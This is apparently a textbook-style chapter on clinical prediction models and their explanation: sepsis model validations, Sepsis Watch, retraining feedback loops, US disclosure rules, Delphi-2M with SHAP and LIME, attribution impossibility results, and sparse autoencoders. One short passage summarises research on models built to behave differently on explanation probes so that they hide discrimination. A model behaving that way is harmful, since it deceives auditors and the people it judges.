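The updated model is also much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past records. They also calculated the AUC using only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

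| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors acted | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 21 |

The first version's AUC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison doesn't show that a sepsis model has to be complex, because Epic also adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune the model to their own patients. Those changes might have improved a readable model too.

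The new version's good results before doctors acted suggest that it depends less on their suspicions. But the researchers could count only patients who eventually received antibiotics and a culture, so a case that everybody missed would not appear. Staff also saw the alerts during the study, so an alert may have prompted the orders that defined a case. Sepsis rates stayed about the same as before, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

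The same score can mean different things in different places. In the table, a score of 20 is above the cut-off at Michigan and well below it at Emory. A doctor who has moved between the two would not learn of this difference from the score or the alert.

In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found that the measured performance of Epic's sepsis model depends heavily on how it is tested. They evaluated the version Epic supplies, before local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one high score per patient. When they instead checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

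The hourly test is probably closer to a nurse's experience, but it is also strict. Sepsis at Tufts mostly developed soon after arrival, and a test that compares patients at the same hour doesn't count the model's ability to score new arrivals higher than patients on their third day. The four-system study also evaluated individual predictions, over 12 hours, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations still used the first.

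### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University's hospital took another approach with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system whose developers decided not to explain its individual predictions. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked on the system, describe how it was built and introduced in *The Human Body is a Black Box*.

The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in chronological order. The team gave several reasons for leaving it unexplained. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and they don't fully understand how the condition develops. Regulators also promote one standard treatment regardless of the cause, so a doctor who agrees that a patient has sepsis will give much the same treatment whatever the network relied on.

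The team focused on testing the system at Duke. They trained the network on the hospital's records, compared it with other methods, and had clinicians review patient charts to set the cut-off. The AUC was 0.943 on emergency visits from a later six-month period. This test used new patients at the same hospital, so it was not an external validation. The system then ran silently for three months, during which only four clinicians who had helped design it could see the scores.

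Duke's earlier warning system interrupted doctors directly, with more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Duke learned from this and had Sepsis Watch send its scores to a trained nurse from the rapid response team, who watches them on a tablet. When a patient's score passes 60%, the nurse phones the doctor in the emergency department. If the doctor decides to treat the patient, the nurse tracks the treatment until every recommended step is complete. About one in five patients above this cut-off had sepsis, so the doctor often had good reason not to treat.

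Nurses soon began to open the patient's record before calling the doctor, although nobody had told them to. They expected questions and wanted to describe the whole case. In effect, the nurses supplied a reason for concern that the network had not given, but their reason could differ from whatever had raised the score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs need no explanation but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes considerable work.

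The developers also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a medicine label. It tells users that the network is not interpretable and that nobody has tested it in intensive care. It also tells them not to use the model to diagnose sepsis, and to stop using it if its performance declines or staff raise concerns. An outside safety board oversaw the project, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

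According to the sheet, the workflow improved compliance with the recommended treatment. The nurses and their follow-up calls contributed to that result as much as the network did. The team registered a clinical trial in advance, but there appears to be no published trial result showing that fewer patients died. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues cite a validation of Sepsis Watch at several other sites and note that Sepsis Watch's reported accuracy is generally higher than that of Epic's second version.

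### Is a tested model good enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that for such systems, evidence of accuracy in a defined use should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism isn't settled. They do so because studies show that patients benefit. Theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful.

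In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add that a post-hoc explanation may give doctors only a false sense that they understand the opaque model. They want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate.

Sendak and colleagues compare risk scores to laboratory tests, which are a closer comparison than drugs because doctors combine both scores and test results with other information. Most doctors couldn't describe how a laboratory measures lactate, but they know how often such tests are wrong and trust the rules that keep laboratories reliable.

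One objection is that a drug trial specifies the dose, the illness and the kind of patient, and the tablet is the same in every pharmacy. A prediction model, however, depends on records that vary with a hospital's habits and patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the Epic model's first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

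This shows that a single validation isn't enough, but not that an explanation would do better. Testing on local patients revealed the AUC of 0.63 in Michigan, which a doctor there could not have learned from a list of reasons for one patient's score. Still, knowing the inputs can help people decide what to test. Anyone who knew that the first version used antibiotics as an input had a reason to check how accurate it was before treatment began, which researchers did not report until 2024.

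The other objection is that an AUC describes how a model ranks many patients, but a clinician has to decide when to overrule one patient's score. She often doesn't know whether the score already reflects what she has seen at the bedside. At Duke she can examine the patient and ignore the score, which works reasonably well because a false alarm only leads to a phone call. It works less well when a score is wrongly low, because nobody calls about that patient. The first Epic model gave no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

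London's argument depends on someone having tested the model, but for years most hospitals using Epic's model had no independent test results. The argument also does not settle whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong scores in practice, which a later randomized experiment examined.

### When doctors act on the predictions

The usual remedy for a changing population is to retrain the model on newer records. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to show how retraining can go wrong when the model has been useful.

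Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient in intensive care is likely to die. Her doctors intervene and she survives, so the hospital's records now contain a patient with signs of danger and a good outcome. If developers retrain the model on enough such records, it will learn that those signs are less dangerous than they are. Intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data in the same way, but here the model's own warnings prompt the treatment that distorts the data.

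Vaid and colleagues used data from about 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In one experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten successive periods, trained a model on the first to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the patients the model had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

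Even when the model's warnings saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths, the model would wrongly flag 73% of survivors, up from 56% before retraining.

These figures are hard to apply to a real hospital. The simulation assumed that staff would neglect some patients with low scores and that 1% of those the model had correctly classified as safe would come to harm, which may account for some of the decline. Also, once the records list a saved patient as a survivor, the correct warning about her can count as a false alarm, so some of the apparent loss may not come from worse predictions.

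The effect can spread to other models. In a second experiment, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the team then built a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths. When warnings prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83, but it gave more false alarms and tended to overestimate risk.

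The team tried recording whose care a prediction had changed and leaving those patients out of the training data. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored performance. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, which accompanied the published version in 2023, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly start tracking these patients. Few electronic records show whether a doctor acted because of an alert.

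A good validation result from before a model goes into use may therefore not hold afterwards, and a later test on ordinary records can't easily show why. Running a new model silently avoids the problem for a while. Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic versions silently in their 2026 study because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### What American developers have to disclose

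The main federal disclosure rule, HTI-1, covers companies that sell certified health record software. Since January 2025, it has required them to give users 31 items of information about each prediction model they supply. These include the intended use, uses to avoid, the inputs, the source of the training data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and any external validation. The rule covers Epic's sepsis model because Epic supplies it with certified software. It does not require a hospital that builds its own model, as Duke did, to disclose this information.

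HTI-1 addresses secrecy more than complexity. It doesn't require companies to publish their formulas, meet a minimum accuracy or explain a particular patient's score. In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed removing its "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so hospitals should check the rule's current status before relying on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction tools as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation and the software meets other conditions. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and listed sepsis-alert software among its examples of devices. In January 2026 the agency replaced that guidance with a more permissive version, but the independent-review condition remains because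 it is part of the law.

That condition comes closest to requiring a reason for a score, and an opaque model will have trouble meeting it. The developer can still ask the FDA to authorize the model as a device, with evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use.

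## Delphi-2M and the attribution of a prediction to its inputs

Developers who want to give clinicians some basis for an opaque score often use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. Like Deep Patient before it, Delphi-2M predicts many diseases from a person's medical history. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues presented the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Nature, 2025) and used SHAP, a common feature attribution method, to examine it.

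### From a medical history to daily rates

Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model receives a text cut into word fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Delphi-2M receives a list of diagnoses, each with the age at which it first entered the person's records, and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. The list for a made-up woman might look like this:

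```
age 0     female
age 34    asthma
age 39    no event
age 47    gallstones
age 52    inflammation of the pancreas
```

Smoking, alcohol use and body mass index also have tokens. The developers added "no event" tokens at random ages, one every five years on average, because the model makes predictions only at a token, and a healthy young person might otherwise go decades without one.

The network turns each token into 120 numbers and passes them through 12 layers. In each layer, it updates a token's numbers with information from the tokens before it, in proportions it computes afresh for each history. After the final layer, the last token's 120 numbers represent the whole history. As with Deep Patient's 500 values, training doesn't assign a medical meaning to any of these numbers.

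From these numbers, the network computes a raw output, called a logit, for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. The logits convert into rates and probabilities:

```
rate_i                        = exp(logit_i)      (events per day)
P(disease i within a year)    = 1 - exp(-365.25 * rate_i)
P(disease i is the next one)  = rate_i / (sum of all rates)
```

A rate of 0.0001 per day, for example, means a risk of about 3.6% over a year. Software can also simulate a person's future by drawing the next disease and its date at random from these rates, adding both to the list and repeating.

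Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Deep Patient's autoencoders. Its developers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers. They published their code, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to explaining the model's predictions. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version built from that code that runs on the user's own computer.

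### How well it predicts

Shmatko and colleagues report these average AUCs across diseases:

| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| UK participants not used in training, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same, predicting ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK participants, diagnoses in a later year | 0.69 |
| 1.93 million Danes, diagnoses in a later year | 0.67 |

In the first two tests, the team compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model could not score well just by predicting more illness in older people. The 0.76 still includes some easy cases, because doctors often refine a diagnosis over a few weeks, so one entry quickly follows another. The later-year tests avoid this by leaving a year between the last record used and the diagnoses to be predicted.

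The Danish result is an external validation, and the team did not adjust any parameters for it. A drop of only 0.02 is a good result given that most people in the later-year UK test had also supplied training data, and that the Danish records had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight.

Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, and it predicted death better than such scores do. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects a person's blood sugar over the past few months. Doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, and Delphi-2M receives no test results.

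The simulated futures are much less certain than the AUCs might suggest. When the simulations started from people's histories up to age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and fewer than 14% after 20 years. With age and sex alone, 12% to 13% were correct. Shmatko and colleagues say chance strongly influences the predictions for any one person. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that the ability to simulate realistic histories also makes it easier to produce plausible ones that are not clinically valid.

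### Shapley values

Suppose a model gives a person with diagnoses A and B a 12% risk of some disease. The predicted risk would be 2% with neither diagnosis, 5% with A alone and 4% with B alone. Together the two diagnoses add 10 percentage points, but it isn't obvious how to divide those points between them, because A adds 3 if it is counted first and 8 if it is counted after B.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, averages over the possible orders:

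| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 − 2 = 3 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| B, then A | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The shares add up to the full 10 points. A accounts for 3 points by itself and B for 2. The other 5 arise only when a person has both diagnoses, and the rule splits them equally.

With n inputs, the share of input i is

```
share_i = sum over every set S that leaves out i of

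          |S|! (n - |S| - 1)!
          -------------------  *  [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]
                  n!
```

Here v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which applies this rule to prediction models. They showed that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

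Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because a person with 20 diagnoses has 1,048,576 possible combinations of them. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results. The fit gives the most weight to combinations that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs, because the effect of one input, alone or added to the rest, is clearest in these. With 20 inputs, the weight falls from 0.05 for a combination containing one input to about a millionth for a combination containing ten.

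Shmatko and colleagues used another of the software's approximations, which hides one or several tokens at a time. They applied it to the logits, which are logarithms of rates, so each share in Delphi-2M multiplies the risk instead of adding to it as in the example. If the percentages above were rates, A would multiply the risk by about 2.7 and B by about 2.2, together raising it sixfold, from 2 to 12.

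### What the model sees when an input is absent

Calculating an input's Shapley value requires the model's prediction without that input, but most models can't run with an input missing. SHAP software has to replace the missing input with a substitute, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the resulting value.

Under the heart-risk score that gives one point for each decade of age over fifty, a 70-year-old gets two points for age. If the baseline is a clinic whose patients are 60 on average, age gets a share of +1, which counts against the patient. If the baseline is a nursing home with an average age of 80, the share is −1, which counts in the patient's favour. The patient and the model are the same in both cases, and both explanations are correct, provided that the reader knows which baseline was used.

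The usual baseline is an average over the training data. Delphi-2M's developers instead replaced a hidden diagnosis with a "no event" token and a hidden sex token with the opposite sex. The share of a prediction attributed to a diagnosis therefore comes from comparing the patient's history with one in which nothing happened at that age, while the share attributed to "female" comes from comparing the woman with a man who has the same history.

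Such substitutions can create impossible people. If a woman's history includes complications of childbirth, changing only her sex produces a man who has given birth. The training data presumably contained few or no such histories, so the model had little or no basis for learning to make a sensible prediction for this one, but the prediction still counts towards the shares. Lundberg and Lee's usual approximation has a similar problem, because it treats the inputs as independent when it fills in the missing ones.

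### What SHAP showed about Delphi-2M

For one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. The participant later developed the cancer, and that diagnosis raised the predicted rate of death almost 10,000-fold.

A doctor can use the first of these explanations, because it identifies part of the medical history and the connection makes anatomical sense. But a 19-fold increase can still leave a small risk. If 4 in 10,000 people of that age develop pancreatic cancer each year, 19 times that rate is below 1%. The explanation also doesn't show whether the digestive illnesses helped to cause the cancer or were early effects of an undiagnosed tumour. If they were early effects, treating them would not prevent the cancer, although they could still be a reason to look for it.

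Shmatko and colleagues also averaged the shares over 100,639 people to measure how each diagnosis affected the predicted rate of every other. Most effects were increases, usually between diseases in the same broad group, such as mental disorders. A cancer diagnosis affected the predicted rate of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia, or blood poisoning, dropped sharply. A standard statistical analysis of the same records found the same difference, which is good evidence that the model had learned a real pattern and that SHAP had represented it correctly.

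Disease X often raised the predicted rate of disease Y about as much as Y raised that of X. Shmatko and colleagues trace this symmetry to the way the network stores diagnoses, with those that tend to occur together placed close to each other. Causes usually run one way, so the symmetry is a reason to read the shares as showing which diseases occur together. The researchers also caution against treating the model's patterns as causes that someone could act on to change a person's health.

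### Septicaemia and the source of the records

Some of the patterns come from how UK Biobank collected its data. It combined participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and the cancer and death registries, but did not have every source for every person and period. Someone whose hospital records are missing will rarely have an entry for septicaemia, because 93% of those diagnoses come from hospitals. Any other hospital diagnosis shows that a person's hospital records are included, and Delphi-2M learned to use this. The rate of septicaemia it predicted was eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times as high.

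This resembles the shortcut used by the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital, but it is harder to separate from real medical risk. People who have been in hospital are often sicker, and some really are more likely to get septicaemia. The team concludes only that some of these associations appear to be artefacts.

The eightfold figure comes from comparing the model's predictions, not from SHAP. The averaged SHAP values showed the same pattern once the team sorted the diseases by the source of their records, with diseases having larger effects on others from the same source. The pattern would be very hard to notice in an explanation for one patient, which might list an earlier heart attack as a reason for a high septicaemia rate. Most doctors would find that believable. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia data, recognizing the problem required knowing how the records were produced.

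In the Danish test, diagnoses came from a national hospital register, so having a hospital record gave little information about which sources were available for a person. If Delphi-2M owed most of its accuracy to this artefact, its average AUC would probably have fallen by more than 0.02 in that test, though the average could hide larger losses for diseases such as septicaemia.

Another artefact came from the entries for smoking, alcohol and weight, which UK Biobank recorded when people joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. People had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before these entries, and a model could learn to associate the entries themselves with a higher risk of death. To break this link, the developers moved the entries to random ages, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the true effects of all three factors in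 the model, so a small SHAP value for smoking is not evidence that smoking does little harm.

### Two inputs that matter and get zero

Shapley values can also hide inputs that matter to a prediction. The network with two drugs gives 1 to patients who take exactly one drug and 0 to everyone else. For a patient who takes both, with "neither drug" as the baseline, the calculation is:

| Order | Added by first drug | Added by second drug |
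|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Second, then first | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Both drugs get an attribution of zero, although stopping either one would change the output from 0 to 1. If the baseline were instead the average of all four kinds of patient, each drug would get −0.25. The second result at least shows that the drugs matter, but neither result shows that the effect of one depends on the other.

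The calculation is correct. The output for this patient is the same as for a patient on neither drug, so there is no difference to divide between the drugs. Zero is a drug's share of that difference, and a doctor would be wrong to read it as "this drug makes no difference." Opposite effects could cancel in Delphi-2M too, for example if one diagnosis raised a rate in some combinations and lowered it in others.

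### LIME

LIME, which is slightly older than SHAP, starts from the idea that a complicated model may be nearly linear in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It creates variants of the case by removing some of its inputs at random, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum g to the model's outputs f:

```
minimise  sum over variants z of  closeness(z) * [ f(z) - g(z) ]^2
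```

Variants that resemble the original case get more weight, and the user sets how many inputs the simple model g may use. In the paper's illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

The method can reveal shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

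The difference between LIME and SHAP lies mainly in how they weight the variants. In the example with diagnoses A and B, a simple fit in the style of LIME, in which each missing diagnosis halves a variant's weight, gives different numbers from the Shapley values:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| LIME-style fit | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Removing one diagnosis and running the model again | 8 | 7 |

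As the fit gives more weight to close variants, its results get closer to 8 and 7. Its shares don't have to add up to 10, and here they add up to almost 12. Lundberg and Lee consider this a fault, and argue that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, while their own follow from the three properties. But a doctor who wants to know how much lower the score would be without A needs the 8, which is not a Shapley value.

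Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, a weighted sum may not explain the prediction faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model and showing the user the result. On the two-drug network the fit would be poor, so the user would have reason not to rely on the explanation.

### When explanations disagree

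Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

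The team then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on news articles, photographs, and data about defendants and loan applicants. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 facts about each applicant. They disagreed even more on text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

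LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, however, when both divided the picture into the same patches. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For two gradient methods that scored single pixels, it was 0.001. So how much methods disagree depends partly on what they treat as an input.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the table for A and B shows, but disagreement is a problem when users don't know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, including students and researchers, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Their choices varied, but they picked Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. They justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date in about a third of answers, and by the explanation's match with their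 intuition in another third. Relying on intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure covers only the 14 who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users might then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

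### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from both methods. They built models whose predictions for real people depended entirely on race or sex, but whose explanations pointed to harmless inputs. This is possible because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which the model can handle differently from real ones.

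A regulator therefore can't clear a lender's model by reading such explanations. A better check is to compare the model's decisions on real applicants from different groups, because the hidden discrimination still affects those decisions. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of deception.

### The impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied models that were not built to mislead. They proved that for flexible models, the shares that SHAP and integrated gradients assign to inputs can be no better than guessing for predicting what would happen if an input changed.

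Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone, the average score is 0.5, and one applicant gets 0.7. Income is the only input, so its share is the whole difference, +0.2. In one possible model, the score keeps rising with income, and a pay rise would help this applicant. In another, the score peaks just below the applicant's income and then falls, so a pay rise would hurt. The share is +0.2 in both models because it depends only on the applicant's score and the average score, not on how the score changes with income.

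The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any method whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and which gives an input the same share as it would get alone when the model simply adds up separate effects. Suppose a user applies some rule to the shares to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". If sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance that it correctly reports the first, both measured on the least favourable model, then

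```
sensitivity + specificity <= 1
```

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

The proof needs three assumptions. The input must be able to take many values, as income can. The baseline must include values some distance from the person's own. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any way for values close to the person's, while compensating further away so that the share stays the same. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and the shares give the right answer for them.

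This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but not that training on real data tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and give two further pieces of evidence. They prove that, for a very simple family of curved models, the share would have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, including one about credit approval, and moved each input by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output actually changed.

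SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a related local method sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods performed close to chance on images. The networks were small and the images were simple, and the team treated each pixel as a separate input, which is a harsher test than scoring whole patches. The results on tabular data are more relevant to medicine and credit.

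The theorem applies only partly to Delphi-2M, because the proof requires inputs that can take many values. The age at diagnosis meets this requirement, but the diagnosis itself is either in the history or not. The two-drug patient shows that attributions to yes/no inputs can also mislead, though for a different reason.

### Replies and ways round the problem

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, using a rule with clear properties. It was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input, but many of its uses treat it as if it did. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. A credit applicant who reads that income counted for +0.2 will also tend to conclude that earning more would help.

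Another response is to give shares to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because shares for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated. For the two-drug patient, an explanation could give +1 to each drug and −2 to the combination, which is more informative than two zeros. Such explanations can be longer, since 20 diagnoses form 190 pairs.

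Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They give a formula for checking whether a model responds to an input at all. If the output can't change faster than the input, the chance of detecting a response after n random tries is

```
1 - (1 - 2e/d)^n
```

where d is how far the input may move and e is the smallest change in the output that matters. With d at 5% and e at 1%, five tries detect a response 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may move together, a chance of just over 90% takes about 20,000 tries, so the method is cheap for one question and expensive for an open-ended search.

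A researcher could test Delphi-2M the same way as Deep Patient, by deleting entries and running the model again. For a person with 20 diagnoses, deleting each one and each pair in turn takes only 210 runs.

SHAP is still used for models of this type, sometimes alongside such direct tests. *Sequential pattern transformer (SPT)* (Assadi Shalmani, Khani and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the next diagnoses of people with type 2 diabetes, based on the hospital records of 258,460 patients in Maryland. Its explanations combine SHAP values with simulations of how the prediction would change if the patient's history were different.

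## Sparse autoencoders inside a clinical prediction model

SHAP and LIME divide a prediction among the model's inputs. They do not show whether a network like Delphi-2M has combined dozens of diagnoses into a concept like "failing kidneys" to reach its answer. Newer research looks for such concepts in the network's hidden values, mainly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite those values as a few active features from a large dictionary. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, tried this on the health-record model FlatASCEND. They found some features that a doctor would recognise, but also several reasons not to rely on them yet.

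### Three concepts in two hidden units

One hidden unit can take part in many concepts, so finding the patients for whom its value is highest and looking for what they have in common often fails to reveal a concept. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, each concept is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across the units.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and stores three concepts:

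```
kidney trouble     ( 1.0,  0.00)
infection          (-0.5,  0.87)
recent surgery     (-0.5, -0.87)
```

A concept's reading is the sum of the patient's two hidden values, each multiplied by the concept's corresponding value. A patient with only an infection has the hidden values −0.5 and 0.87. The reading is 1 for infection and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and a later layer can set negative readings to zero. Two units are therefore enough for three concepts, as long as each patient has only one. For a patient with kidney trouble and an infection, both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. A patient with all three has hidden values of zero, the same as a patient with none.

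Someone looking only at the first unit would see high values in kidney patients and low values in patients with an infection or recent surgery, and no medical term fits that combination. Larger networks can represent many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Researchers call this account the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that units with several meanings don't by themselves prove superposition, and that sparse autoencoders can find readable features even in networks without it. Finding such features in a hospital model is therefore not evidence that the model stores concepts in superposition.

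### From 384 hidden values to 16 active features

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from the hidden values alone, without anyone naming the concepts first. It assumes that the data contain many concepts but that only a few apply at any one point in a patient's record. With h for the hidden values, and the sizes used for FlatASCEND, the calculation is:

```
z    = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)     3,072 features, all but 16 set to zero
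h'   = W_dec z + b_dec           384 reconstructed values

loss = sum over the 384 values of (h - h')^2
```

The encoder computes 3,072 weighted sums of the 384 hidden values, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a list of 384 numbers in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each of the 16 remaining features by its direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to bring this reconstruction as close as possible to the original hidden values, and leaves the prediction model unchanged.

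In the two-unit example, a dictionary that contained the three directions and kept one feature would rebuild the infection patient exactly but could not rebuild a patient with two of the conditions. The number of features kept therefore matters a great deal. In one set of FlatASCEND tests, the autoencoder could reconstruct 67% of the variation when it kept 8 features and 94% when it kept 32.

Deep Patient used autoencoders for a different purpose, to compress records for prediction. A sparse autoencoder has more features than the model has hidden values, and the limit on active features encourages each one to specialise. But the loss doesn't reward medical meaning here either, so a person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards by looking at the entries that activate it.

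### What FlatASCEND's features respond to

FlatASCEND is a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record and when it will happen. Unlike Delphi-2M, it receives test results, sorted into levels. One token, for example, stands for a result in the highest fifth for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Sainsbury and colleagues worked mainly with MIMIC-IV, a public database with 425,000 admissions to one hospital, and INSPECT, which covers 19,000 outpatients. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of ten points in the network, numbered from layer 0 at the input to layer 9.

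On INSPECT, the layer-0 features mostly copy the input. They respond to an average of 2.9 kinds of token, and 46% respond to only one. At layer 6 the average is 29.9, and almost no feature responds to only one. The team interprets this as a progression from individual entries to clinical concepts. The count alone can't establish that, because a feature that responds to 30 of the 220 possible tokens could represent a clinical concept or an unrelated mix. The layer-6 features do show some order, since 92% drew more than half of their activity from one category, such as laboratory tests or drugs. But these categories are so broad that a feature for any two unrelated blood tests would count as orderly.

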